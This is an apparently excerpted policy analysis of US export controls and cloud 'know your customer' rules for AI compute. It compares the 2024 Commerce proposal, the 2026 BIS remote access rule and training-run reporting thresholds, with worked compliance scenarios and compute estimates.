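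US banks have had to run customer identification programs since the early 2000s. They collect each customer's name, address and identification number, and check enough of this information to form a reasonable belief that they know who the customer is. If the customer is a company, they generally also identify anyone who owns at least 25 percent of it and one person who runs it. The 2024 proposal for cloud providers borrowed much of this, including the term "customer identification program".

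Customer checks at cloud providers differ from those at banks in two ways. A bank carries out its customers' payments, so it sees the amount and usually the other party, and it can report a payment that looks suspicious. A cloud provider may see only that a customer is keeping 1,000 chips busy. Banks also look for a person at the end of the ownership chain, because their checks are meant to catch people who hide money behind companies. Coverage under the 2026 rule depends instead on where the company at the top of the chain has its headquarters. A Shenzhen company with ten thousand small shareholders has no 25 percent owner for a bank to find, but it is clearly a covered company.

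| Question | US banks | 2024 cloud customer proposal | 2026 remote access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Name, address and identification number | Name, address, contact and payment details | Whatever the data center's own checks show |
| Who owns it? | Usually individuals with 25 percent, plus one person who runs it | Individuals with 25 percent or "substantial control" | Any direct or indirect ownership or control from Macau or a Country Group D:5 country |
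| Where is it based? | Address | Address, place of incorporation and places of use | Headquarters of the company and of its ultimate parent |
| What is it doing? | Payments pass through the bank | Large training runs, in separate reports | Matters for the recommender exception and for models trained on someone else's behalf |

### The 2024 proposal's providers and customers

The Commerce Department wrote the proposal to carry out two executive orders, President Trump's 2021 order on foreign hackers and President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The department was mainly worried about hackers who rent an American server, attack someone and move to another server before investigators catch up. If the hackers rent through a foreign reseller that keeps poor records, investigators may not be able to identify them even with a court order to the American provider.

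The duties would fall on any "United States person" that offers infrastructure as a service. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents, companies organized under US law along with their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. American resellers count as providers too. Foreign subsidiaries do not, so an American company could keep its Malaysian customers outside the program by having a Malaysian subsidiary sign the contracts and run the service.

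The definition of the service is very broad. It includes free trials, a share of one machine, the rental of whole machines, and proxy services, which pass on a user's internet traffic. There is no minimum size, so a provider would have to identify a student in Lyon who rents a small server for an afternoon as well as a company that rents 10,000 chips.

A foreign person is anyone who is not a US person. French and Chinese companies are both foreign persons, but a Chinese citizen living in Ohio is a US person. The Delaware subsidiary of a Beijing company is also a US person, but an account falls outside the program only if the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. A beneficial owner is an individual who holds at least 25 percent of the customer or exercises substantial control over it. An executive in Beijing who directs the Delaware company would probably be a beneficial owner.

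### What providers would collect, check and file

Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would need the customer's name, address, email address, telephone number and means of payment, including any card number or cryptocurrency wallet. A company would also have to state where it is incorporated, who its beneficial owners are and where it will use the service from. The provider would record the IP addresses the customer uses to reach the account, with the date and time of each visit. The department left out national identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome.

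The provider would also have to verify these details, using documents, other means or both, until it had a reasonable belief about who the customer and its owners were. It would need a written procedure for failed checks, setting out when to refuse an account, when to allow limited use while it kept checking, and when to close the account. It would have to keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

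American providers would be allowed to deal only with foreign resellers that ran an identification program of the same standard. If the department asked for a reseller's written program, the provider would have ten days to hand it over. A provider that knew a reseller had not fixed its failings would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

Every year, each provider would certify to the department that it had reviewed and updated its program. The first filing would describe how the provider verified foreign customers and watched for hacking and large training runs. It would also give the number of customers, list the foreign resellers and account for each foreign customer whose identity the provider could not verify. Providers would keep the names of verified customers on file until investigators asked for them, rather than routinely sending them to the department.

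Under the Commerce Department's proposal, the department could exempt a provider from most of these requirements if it ran an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program." The provider would have to identify warning signs of hacking, look for them and respond, for example by suspending an account. Senior management would have to approve the program. The department would also consider whether the provider shared data with others in the industry and helped law enforcement. It would consult the defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs before granting an exemption, and could revoke the exemption at any time.

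The exemption makes sense for hacking, because a provider that quickly detects an attack from its servers may do more good than one that keeps detailed records on the attacker. It makes less sense for AI, because training a model doesn't look like an attack and wouldn't trigger the same detection systems. The department seems to have recognized this problem, since an exempt provider would still have to report large training runs.

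### What it would cost

The department estimated that the proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The lower figure is its count of core cloud providers. The upper figure adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers in 2020 census data, although the department thought most did not resell cloud services. It estimated the cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, with start-up expenses spread over ten years.

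The upper figure is more than 600 times the lower one, so the range is nearly useless for deciding whether the program is worth its cost. Spread evenly over 1,837 firms, $171.7 million comes to about $93,000 each. That is a minor expense for the four companies that the department says dominate the market, but a noticeable one for a reseller with five employees.

The estimates cover administrative work, such as reading the rule, writing a program and filing certificates, but not lost sales. The department could not say how many foreign resellers there were, and it excluded their compliance costs because those would fall on foreign companies. It expected that identifying a customer, verifying the customer's identity and keeping the record would take 20 minutes on average. That seems plausible for an individual with a passport and a credit card, but it is hard to believe for a company owned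 by other companies in three countries.

### Objections and replies

In the proposal, the department answered objections from 21 comments on a September 2021 notice. These objections therefore predate the AI reporting requirement and the reseller duties, which came from Biden's 2023 order.

Most commenters expected the customer checks to be a substantial burden, and some asked for freedom to match the checks to the risk. The department largely agreed, so the proposal sets the minimum data that providers must collect but lets each provider choose how to verify it. The department also accepted the argument that covering foreign subsidiaries would go beyond Trump's order. Some commenters wanted to exempt companies with good security, while others thought any exemption would defeat the purpose of the rule.

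On privacy, commenters asked the department to respect European and Californian data protection law. It replied that the information was either not protected or fell within an exemption, but did not name the exemption. This is a thin answer for a reseller in, say, Germany. EU law allows companies to process personal data when they have a legal duty to do so, but the duty has to come from EU law or a member state's law. The reseller would need some other justification for collecting passports because an American regulation told its supplier to insist on it. (Other commenters wanted the department to go further and help investigators recover data about internet domain owners that European privacy law had made harder to get.)

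Some commenters warned that the power to restrict accounts would drive foreign customers to foreign providers. The department responded by requiring the Secretary of Commerce to consider the competitive harm before using that power. The identity checks could have the same effect. A customer in Dubai that doesn't want to name its owners to an American company could go to a European one, which wouldn't have to ask for their names unless it was reselling American services.

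Identity checks would probably not stop many capable hackers, who can rent a small server with a stolen card, and a few commenters said the whole program would fail for that reason. A developer that wants 10,000 chips for a year has to negotiate a contract and pay many millions of dollars, so it is unlikely to use a false name. It could, however, sign through a genuine subsidiary with an unfamiliar name. For AI developers, checking who owns the customer therefore matters much more than checking identity documents.

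### A proposal without a final rule

Comments on the 2024 proposal closed on 29 April 2024. The Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal since then. A proposed rule is not binding, so American providers seem to have no general federal duty to find out who their foreign customers are, although they have to avoid customers on the sanctions list and many check identities for their own reasons.

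The department would have trouble finalizing the text as it stands, because President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Trump's 2021 order still supports the checks on a provider's direct customers. The legal basis for the foreign resellers' duties is less certain. The preamble attributes them to Biden's order, but Trump's order also calls for procedures to verify a foreign "sub-lessee", which arguably describes a reseller's customer. The draft regulation lists Trump's order, but not Biden's, among its legal authorities, so the department may be able to keep the reseller duties.

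Meanwhile, the government began to require customer checks as a condition of getting chips. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes that the Trump administration had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule but still applied many of its customer-check requirements, country by country or case by case. When BIS agreed in January 2026 to consider allowing sales of chips such as the H200 to China, its notice in the Federal Register (2026) required the company receiving them to run "rigorous" checks to keep unauthorized parties from using them remotely. The November rule extended this approach to foreign data centers in general.

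### The two-layer check

The license requirement in section 744.24 depends on what the supplier knows, which can give suppliers a reason not to ask about a data center's customers. A supplier that never asks may never learn anything that would require a license.

Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025) pointed out that three BIS documents of May 2025 all relied on treating awareness of a high probability as knowledge. That helps BIS when a supplier has ignored obvious signs, but is less useful when no signs have surfaced because nobody looked.

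Under Note 3 to this section of the new rule, as quoted by National Law Review, a supplier that wants to show it lacked knowledge is expected to get information from the foreign data center about its customer checks, and to be able to produce that information. Those checks must cover whether any customer is under "direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. BIS says it wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spinoffs.

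If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS treats this as a red flag that "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" unless the supplier resolves it before shipping. Suppose an operator in Norway orders 2,000 H100s from a server builder but says its customer list is confidential. The builder has no evidence of a Chinese customer, but it can no longer safely ship without a license. It can press for an answer, apply for a license or turn down the order.

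BIS does not seem to have explained what resolves a red flag. An operator might sometimes resolve one by showing that its site is too small to exceed the threshold. For example, a site that will hold only 600 H100s and shares no work with other sites cannot exceed it, whoever its customers are. The supplier would still have to consider the 50 percent test under section 744.23.

It is also unclear how much the data center has to hand over. Information "regarding" its checks could mean a description of its procedures or the result for each customer. The second reading seems more likely, because the information has to be sufficient to verify compliance, and a good procedure does not prove that there are no Chinese customers. Data centers won't like handing over a list of customers and their owners, because it is commercially valuable and the supplier receiving it may do business with their competitors.

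In its summary of the rule, BIS describes data centers as "required to perform robust due diligence". In practice, much of the pressure on a foreign operator comes through its supplier. An operator that does no checks may not receive its next order of chips. This pressure works well on an operator that is still growing, but much less well on one that has all the chips it wants. It also depends on the operator answering honestly. A supplier that receives a convincing false customer list does not know who the real customers are, and it has probably done nothing wrong unless something else should have made it suspicious.

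The new check covers far fewer rentals than the 2024 proposal but far more providers. A British company in Norway or a Malaysian one in Johor would have been outside the proposal unless it resold an American provider's services. Both now have to answer their suppliers' questions if they want advanced chips. The new check doesn't apply to servers inside the United States, and nobody has to file the results with BIS unless BIS asks for them.

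### A Singaporean company with a Chinese minority owner

A hypothetical startup headquartered in Singapore wants to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia. A Chinese investor holds 30 percent of its shares, and the founders, who live in Singapore, hold the rest.

If an American provider ran the data center, the 2024 proposal would require it to verify the startup as a foreign customer. If the investor is one person in Hangzhou, that person is a beneficial owner and the provider must verify them too. If the investor is a company, the provider must look for the individuals behind it, because only an individual can be a beneficial owner. Four people who own that company equally would each indirectly own 7.5 percent of the startup, and none would count as a beneficial owner unless they exercised substantial control. The provider's file might then contain no Chinese name. The startup would get its account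 either way, because the proposal requires providers to identify foreign owners but not to turn anyone away.

Under the 2026 rule, a Malaysian data center would have to identify the 30 percent stake, whoever holds it, because the note sets no minimum for ownership. The stake alone doesn't make the startup a covered company, because a 30 percent shareholder is not normally an ultimate parent. If the founders actually run the company, the supplier should not need a license.

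A careful supplier would look beyond the percentage, though. The investor might appoint most of the board or have a veto over the budget, and a company that has "spun off" a subsidiary might keep control of it this way. The wider ownership-or-control test that Jones Day describes is also easier for a compliance department to apply than BIS's headquarters test. Some Singaporean startups will probably lose access to chips they could lawfully rent, because their provider doesn't want to argue about it.

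If the startup uses the chips to train a model for its Chinese investor, and that investor is a covered company, BIS counts the computing power as provided for the investor. An ownership check would not reveal whom the model is for.

### A reseller's anonymous customer

Suppose a Singaporean reseller rents 1,000 H100s and sublets them all to a customer it knows only by an email address and a cryptocurrency wallet.

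Under the 2024 proposal, a reseller that rents from an American provider must collect the customer's name, address and beneficial owners before opening the account, and must follow its written procedure if it can't verify them. The American provider doesn't have to examine the customer itself, but it must act if it receives evidence that the reseller isn't meeting these requirements.

The duty might not extend to a second reseller. In the preamble, the department describes a foreign reseller as someone with an account at a US provider, but a second reseller, buying from the first, would have its account in Singapore. The definition in the draft regulation does not mention a US provider and could cover both, but an American company would struggle to supervise a reseller it has never heard of. The duty does not apply at all if the first reseller rents from the American company's Malaysian subsidiary.

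The 2026 rule has no separate program for resellers. The note refers to "data center customers", which on a narrow reading means only the reseller, whose owners may all be Singaporean. But the license requirement also covers indirect access, so Legal 500 advises companies to ask who ultimately benefits from the computing as well as who signed the contract. If the data center can't identify who is ultimately paying, it can't give its supplier enough information to verify compliance, and BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation.

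A contract in which the reseller promises not to serve covered companies would help the data center, but it is weak evidence when the reseller doesn't know who its own customer is. A smaller rental would be safer. If the reseller rented only 500 H100s, or 7.9 million TPP, the anonymous customer could not exceed the threshold alone, though the data center would still have to consider what its other customers were using.

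### A customer that a Chinese company buys

Finally, suppose a Singaporean company with only Singaporean owners signs a three-year lease for 1,000 H100s in Malaysia. A year later, a company in Shenzhen buys all its shares.

The 2024 proposal would require a provider to make its customers report new beneficial owners, and to recheck their information periodically. The department did not say how often, so an unreported change might go unnoticed for a while. Once the provider learned of the new owners, it would verify them and continue serving the customer. The requirement would matter more for an American customer, because a takeover that added a foreign beneficial owner would bring a previously exempt account into the program.

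Under the 2026 rule, the takeover is much more serious. The supplier is probably safe unless it knew when it shipped the chips that the takeover was likely, because only its knowledge at that time counts. But the customer, which is using 15.8 million TPP, is now a covered company because its ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. The operator therefore needs a license, as it would for any other change to a restricted use.

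This is about as far as BIS's theory of an in-country transfer can extend. The operator has the same chips, customer and contract as the day before, and only the ownership of some shares in Singapore has changed. BIS would presumably say that the data center now serves a company in Shenzhen, which is true in substance, but it is hard to see what the operator has transferred.

The operator can't wait for a court to settle that. The 90-day period for existing services would not help with a later takeover. Before the sale closed, the operator would have to get a license, suspend the service or cut the customer back to 757 H100s, just under the threshold. It can do so only if it hears about the sale in time and the lease allows it to act. Operators will therefore want new leases to require advance notice of a change of ownership and give them a right to suspend service. Suppliers have good reason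 to ask whether the leases contain those terms.

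## Reporting a foreign training run

A cloud provider can identify a customer's foreign owners and still not know what the customer is computing. The US government therefore needs someone to report when a foreign company trains a large model on American servers. In October 2023, President Biden ordered rules that would make cloud providers report these training runs. The Commerce Department drafted them in its 2024 cloud customer proposal, but they never took effect.

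Anyone who revives the reporting requirement will have to decide who reports, which training runs count, when the report is due, what it contains and what officials may do with it. The order and the proposal addressed all five questions, some more carefully than others.

### The order's two reporting duties

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) created one reporting duty for developers and another for cloud providers. Under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industry for national defense, companies developing powerful models had to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety tests. Under IEEPA, cloud providers would have to report foreign customers who trained certain large models.

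The cloud reporting duty relied on the national emergency over malicious cyber activity declared in 2015, as did Trump's 2021 order on foreign hackers. Biden's notice to Congress, which the U.S. House of Representatives published as *An Executive Order Taking Additional Steps to Deal With the National Emergency* (2023), presented his order as a further step in dealing with that emergency.

As a result, the cloud reports had to be about hacking, at least formally. A provider would report only a large model with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". The examples in the proposal's definition include finding software flaws, choosing targets, tricking people into revealing passwords and spreading disinformation. A good general-purpose chatbot can help with several of these, so the definition would exclude few large models.

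It would also be hard to apply, because nobody knows for certain what a model will be able to do before it is trained. The Commerce Department therefore planned to publish technical conditions, possibly including an amount of computing, and to treat any model that met them as covered. It could update the conditions as technology changed without rewriting the regulation. The department does not appear to have published any, which leaves only the interim figure in Biden's order, 10²⁶ operations.

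### Which deals count

The reporting duty would apply to the same American providers as the customer checks, so a US company's Malaysian subsidiary would not have to report. It would cover customers from any foreign country, so a provider would have to report a French developer's training run in Virginia as well as a Chinese developer's.

The reporting rule covers deals made "by, for, or on behalf of" a foreign person. The customer checks treat a Delaware subsidiary of a Beijing company as American, but if that subsidiary rents servers to train a model for its parent, the deal is on behalf of a foreign person and the provider must report it.

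The department gave four examples of reportable deals. In the simplest, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a large model on an American provider's machines. In another, an American company invests in a foreign developer, provides part of the investment as credits for its own cloud service, and has reason to believe the developer will use them to train a large model. AI companies often raise money this way.

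The other two examples involve an American company that trains a model for a foreign client. In one, the planned model is too small to require a report, but the deal becomes reportable when the company changes the training procedure partway through or discovers that the model is more capable than expected. In the other, the American company keeps its machines in a building that someone else owns. The company, not the building's owner, files the report.

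The draft covers deals that result "or could result" in the training of a large model. The word "could" makes it much broader, because any customer with enough chips could train a large model, even if it rented them to run a finished chatbot. A provider could at least rule out some customers by estimating how much computation they could perform. A customer that rents 5,000 H100s for a year and runs them at 40 percent of peak speed can perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is short of 10²⁶, but it could pass that figure with a two-year contract.

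### What a provider has to know

A provider would have to report a deal only if it knew about it. The proposal defines knowledge much as the EAR do, to include awareness that a deal is highly probable. Officials could infer that awareness if the provider had consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them.

This would work well for the biggest customers. A provider that builds a 100,000-chip cluster for an AI company can hardly claim that it never suspected a training run. It would work less well for an unfamiliar company that rents 20,000 chips and doesn't explain why. Providers would have to describe to the department each year how they watched for large training runs, but the draft set no standard for how closely they had to watch. (Whether they could see a run if they tried is a technical question.)

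Under the 2026 remote access rule, BIS presumes that a chip supplier has knowledge if the data center won't answer questions about its customers. The 2024 proposal had no such presumption for training runs, but the department asked the public which warning signs should create one, so a final rule might have been stricter.

### Deadlines and foreign resellers

The provider would file its report within 15 calendar days of the deal "occurring" or of learning about it. In the department's simplest example, signing the agreement alone makes the deal reportable. The government could therefore learn of a run months before it started, and the provider would give the expected start and finish dates on the form.

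The government would learn of the run much later if the provider discovered it only after it began. About 102,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed complete 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, so a report filed 15 days after the start would arrive when the run was about half finished.

If the customer rents from a foreign reseller, the reseller must report a training run to the American provider within 15 days of learning about it, and the provider must send the report to the department within 30 days of the deal. The provider's report can therefore be due before the reseller has to tell it about the run. If a Singaporean reseller learns 25 days after the deal that its customer is training a large model, it has until day 40 to tell the American provider, whose own report was due on day 30.

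American providers would have to make "all reasonable efforts" to ensure that their resellers reported. A provider that found signs of a missed report would notify the reseller and ask for proof that it had complied or fixed the problem. If the reseller still didn't comply, the provider would have to suspend the reseller's service until it gave adequate assurances that it would comply in the future. For a reseller with many customers, a suspension would be far worse than a fine, since a missed report about one customer could cut off service to all of them.

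### What the report contains

The first part of the report identifies the customer and its ultimate owners, mostly with details the provider would already have from the customer checks. It also gives the place the training request came from.

The second part describes the run:

- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and completion dates
- training practices, including the type of accelerator
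- how the customer stores and protects the finished model's parameters
- any security breaches in the past four years that gave someone unauthorized access to the parameters or source code

A provider would know the type of accelerator, but it would have to ask the customer for most of the other details in the report. It would also have to certify that the report was true, correct and complete. A developer in Shanghai has little reason to tell an American company about its security breaches when it knows the answer will go to the US government. The draft has no instructions for a provider whose customer refuses to answer.

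The security questions make most sense for a developer in a friendly country. If a French company trains a powerful model in Virginia, the United States has an interest in whether Chinese hackers could steal it. If the developer is Chinese, the main worry is the developer itself, and good security might make the model harder for US intelligence to study.

The form does not cover the model's purpose, the data the customer is using or the model's performance in safety tests. The department could request more information about anything that raised national security concerns, and the provider would have 15 days to reply. The provider would also have 15 days to correct a report after learning that it was wrong.

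### What officials could do with the report

The proposal would not let officials approve, delay or stop a training run because of a report. Biden's order described the purposes as keeping records and helping investigate deals involving foreign hackers. To close the customer's account, the department would have to use its separate power over malicious cyber activity, and providers would have at least 180 days to act.

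The government would still have learned from the reports which foreign companies were training very large models on American providers' machines, and roughly when the models would be ready. BIS could have used that information to decide whether it needed new export controls.

Failure to report would have been punishable under IEEPA, which sets the maximum civil penalty at the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. For a $150 million contract, the size of the one Moonshot abandoned in Indonesia, the maximum would be $300 million. Willful violations could bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

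### What the revocation changed

On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The revocation removed both the interim threshold and the instruction to write reporting rules for cloud providers.

Trump's revocation of Biden's 2023 AI order weakened the legal basis for the training reports more than for the customer checks. Trump's 2021 order calls for identity checks and records on foreign customers, but it does not mention AI training. The Commerce Department might argue that a training report is a kind of customer record, but that seems weak because the 2021 order is about who has an account, not what the customer does with it.

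The president could easily fix this with a new order that again directs the department to require training reports. IEEPA is still in force, and the 2015 emergency apparently is too. If the order relied on that emergency, the reports would still have to be connected to hacking. If the president instead declared a new emergency over foreign AI development, the department could ask openly about military uses.

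### Counting operations or counting chips

To meet Biden's interim test for foreign customers, a model had to require more than 10²⁶ operations and be trained on a cluster with a peak speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. The cluster's machines had to be in a single data center, with network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second.

Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s at their speed for 16-bit numbers. The 2026 remote access rule starts to apply at 758 H100s. The table compares the two thresholds for a covered company that has exclusive use of a foreign data center's H100s and runs them at 40 percent of peak speed. It assumes an American provider because the order's reporting duty applied only to American providers.

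| H100s | Aggregate TPP | Time to 10²⁵ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations | Meets the order's interim test | License under section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 11.1 million | 14 months | 11.4 years | No | No |
| 758 | 12.0 million | 13 months | 10.6 years | No | Yes |
| 5,000 | 79 million | 58 days | 1.6 years | No | Yes |
| 50,000 | 792 million | 6 days | 58 days | No | Yes |
| 102,000 | 1.6 billion | 3 days | 29 days | Yes | Yes |

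At this rate, a cluster of 758 H100s delivers about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about ten years, and the cluster would be obsolete long before it finished.

The row for 50,000 chips shows an odd result. The customer can finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in two months, but the provider doesn't have to report it because the cluster is too slow. The order had no such condition for developers reporting on their own models. An American company would have had to report the same run on the same chips. (The order refers to the speed of the cluster, not the customer's share of it, so a customer using half of a 102,000-chip cluster might still have counted.)

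The cluster condition made compliance easier for providers, because one that owned no cluster of that size could ignore the reporting duty without examining any customer's work. No publicly known cluster was that large when Biden signed the order, but the condition would cover more customers now. Oracle's abandoned lease to Tencent was reportedly for 100,000 chips, which would fall just short of the threshold if they were H100s and easily exceed it if they were B200s.

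The order also did not specify the bit length of the numbers used in the operations it counts. An H100 can do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a cluster needs only about 50,500 H100s to reach 10²⁰ if 8-bit operations count. BIS's TPP multiplies speed by bit length, which gives the same result for an H100 either way.

The two thresholds also cover different activities. A run threshold applies only to training, while BIS wrote the 2026 rule to limit computing power that companies could use for "training or running" advanced models. If a Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s in Norway to answer users' questions, the run threshold doesn't apply, but the data center's supplier still needs a license if it knows about the rental.

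A high run threshold can miss important models. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, uses 32 billion parameters per token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation, that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3 percent of the order's threshold. A customer with 758 H100s could do that much computing in under four months, though the figure excludes the experiments involved in developing the model. BIS's low chip count therefore makes more sense than a comparison with 10²⁶ operations suggests.

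Counting chips works better for a license requirement, because suppliers and data centers can check the number in advance. Counting operations gives officials more information in a report, but a threshold of 10²⁶ is too high to cover most strong Chinese models. A future rule could require providers to report any foreign customer whose contract gives it enough chips for long enough to pass a lower threshold. Providers could calculate that from their own records, but they would also report many customers who never train a model.

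### Reports from the developer

A developer knows what it is training, so it can give a much better report than its cloud provider can. But it is difficult to make a foreign developer file one.

In September 2024, BIS proposed requiring quarterly reports under the part of Biden's order that relied on the Defense Production Act. Mondaq's *Commerce, BIS Proposes Rule To Require Reporting From Companies* explains that the requirement would cover training runs above 10²⁶ operations and owning clusters faster than 10²⁰ operations per second. Companies would report their activity in the past quarter and their plans for the next six months. BIS would then send questions about security, safety tests and who held the model's parameters, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

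The government would thus have heard about an American developer's run up to six months ahead, but about a foreign customer's run only after the customer had made a deal. Law firms linked the reports to export controls. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares For An AI Warfare Future* (2024) expected them to give the government advance notice of activities it might want to keep from China. Mayer Brown's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Proposal To Require Reporting* (2024) thought they could lead to further licensing controls on AI.

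The proposal would have applied to companies organized in the United States, including their foreign branches, and to individuals who were American or located in the country. It would have covered a Chinese company's Delaware subsidiary but not a developer in Shanghai that rented servers in Virginia. The American owner of those servers would have had to report the cluster, but not who was renting it.

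BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule, and the Biden order behind the proposal has been revoked. BIS did send companies a mandatory survey about advanced models in January 2024. Its older regulations for such surveys don't depend on the order, so it could presumably send another to American developers. Winston & Strawn noted that under those regulations, nobody has to report anything until BIS asks.

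California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training and later fine-tuning. Developers who exceed the threshold must publish information about a new model when they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety plan and regularly send the state summaries of certain risk assessments. The law does not require anyone to announce the start of a training run.

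SB 53 isn't limited to Californian or American companies. A Chinese developer that offered a large enough model to people in California would probably have to comply. If it used the model only in China, California would have little basis for applying the law, even if the developer trained the model on servers in Virginia.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Its scope is clearer because it covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so a foreign developer could fall under it by renting servers there. Like California, New York would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no American assets.

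The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a report on the training run itself. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the EU threshold or of learning that it will. EU lawmakers pointed out in the act's preamble that developers reserve computing power in advance, so they can tell before training ends that a model will pass the threshold.

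The act applies to foreign developers that put their models on the EU market, wherever they train them. A Chinese company that trains a model in Johor must notify the Commission if it offers the model in Paris, but not if it offers it only in China. The act does not provide for sharing the notice with the US government.

Suppose a Shanghai developer with more than $500 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on 110,000 H100s in Virginia. The table shows who would have to report, assuming the department had adopted Biden's interim test for cloud providers.

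| Measure | Model offered only in China | Model also offered in California, New York and France |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 cloud customer proposal, if in force | The provider reports the run | The provider reports the run |
| September 2024 BIS proposal, if in force | The provider reports the cluster; the developer reports nothing | The provider reports the cluster; the developer reports nothing |
| SB 53 | Probably doesn't bind the developer | Probably binds the developer |
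| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Doesn't bind the developer | Binds the developer |
| EU AI Act | Doesn't bind the developer | Binds the developer |

The laws on developers mostly apply based on where the finished model is marketed, so they don't cover a foreign company that trains a model on American servers and takes it back to its own country. This case worries US officials most, and only the cloud provider's report would have covered it.

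### Federal bills in 2026

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. According to the Congressional Research Service, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to examine certain advanced models before sharing them with other trusted partners. A developer in Shanghai is unlikely to take part in the review, which covers finished models, not training runs.

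Two days after Trump signed that order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it would require developers that have trained the most powerful models and earn more than $500 million a year to publish safety plans, undergo an independent audit every six months and disclose their risk assessments before releasing a model. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

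The draft federal bill sets the same deadlines for reporting safety incidents as California, 15 days and 24 hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The article names four companies as covered, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind, all of them American-owned. The draft would also block state laws on how developers build AI models, for three years. If Congress passed it in that form, the foreign developers now subject to California's SB 53 would face only whatever duties the federal law placed on them.

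The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the safety duties went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Developers would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept outside reviews. None of these duties would require anyone to report that a foreign customer has started a training run.

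In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought the House could vote on a combined package in December. Democrats have since won majorities in both chambers in the midterm elections and will take control in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was unclear what form the new Congress's work on AI would take. The FRONTIER Act, like the Remote Access Security Act, will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January.

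BIS could get some training reports without waiting for Congress. It often attaches conditions to export licenses, so it could approve chips for a data center in Johor on condition that the operator report any covered company's large training runs. These reports wouldn't cover the same companies' runs in Virginia, where they don't need a license.

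## What a cloud provider can see of a customer's work

A cloud provider can report a training run only if it notices one. Providers normally don't look at a customer's code or data without permission, so they would have to infer a training run from how many chips the customer rents, how long it rents them, how heavily it uses them and how much data passes between them.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) argued that what a provider can see could be enough for oversight, because providers bill by the chip-hour and chip-hours can be converted into a number of operations. The paper proposed that US providers check any customer that uses a very large amount of computing. It opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers because a provider can cut off a rental at any time, while nobody can take back a chip that has gone to China.

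### What providers already record

Five months later, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, worked out what providers collect, partly by interviewing six of them.

| Information | Do providers record it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented and hours used | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power draw and traffic between machines | Yes, to keep the cluster running | Yes, but the work slows down |
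| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Yes, but the work slows down |
| Code, training data and settings | No | Not applicable |

Providers also measure how much data enters and leaves the data center. They know the network layout, because a customer that wants thousands of chips to work on one job has to order fast links between them.

When a customer rents "bare metal", meaning whole machines without the provider's own software on them, the provider loses its easiest way of seeing how busy each chip is, although it still runs the network. A colocation landlord, which owns only the building, may see little more than how much electricity the customer uses. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to measure a chip's use when neither the chip nor its host computer can be trusted, and found that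 delays in computing and memory access give useful clues. A landlord could presumably run such tests only if the lease allowed it.

### From chip-hours to operations

Nscale's site in Norway has 2,304 B200 chips for ByteDance's Singaporean subsidiary. Suppose the subsidiary rents them for exactly one year. A B200 has a TPP of 36,000, so its peak speed on 16-bit numbers is 2,250 trillion operations per second, and a year has about 31.5 million seconds:

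2,304 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 31.5 million ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations

The real number is lower than this ceiling because chips wait for data, wait for one another and break down. In one example, Heim and colleagues assumed that chips achieve 34 percent of their peak performance. The ceiling doubles if the customer uses 8-bit numbers, and doubles again with 4-bit ones.

| Assumption | Operations in one year |
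|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers, peak speed | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
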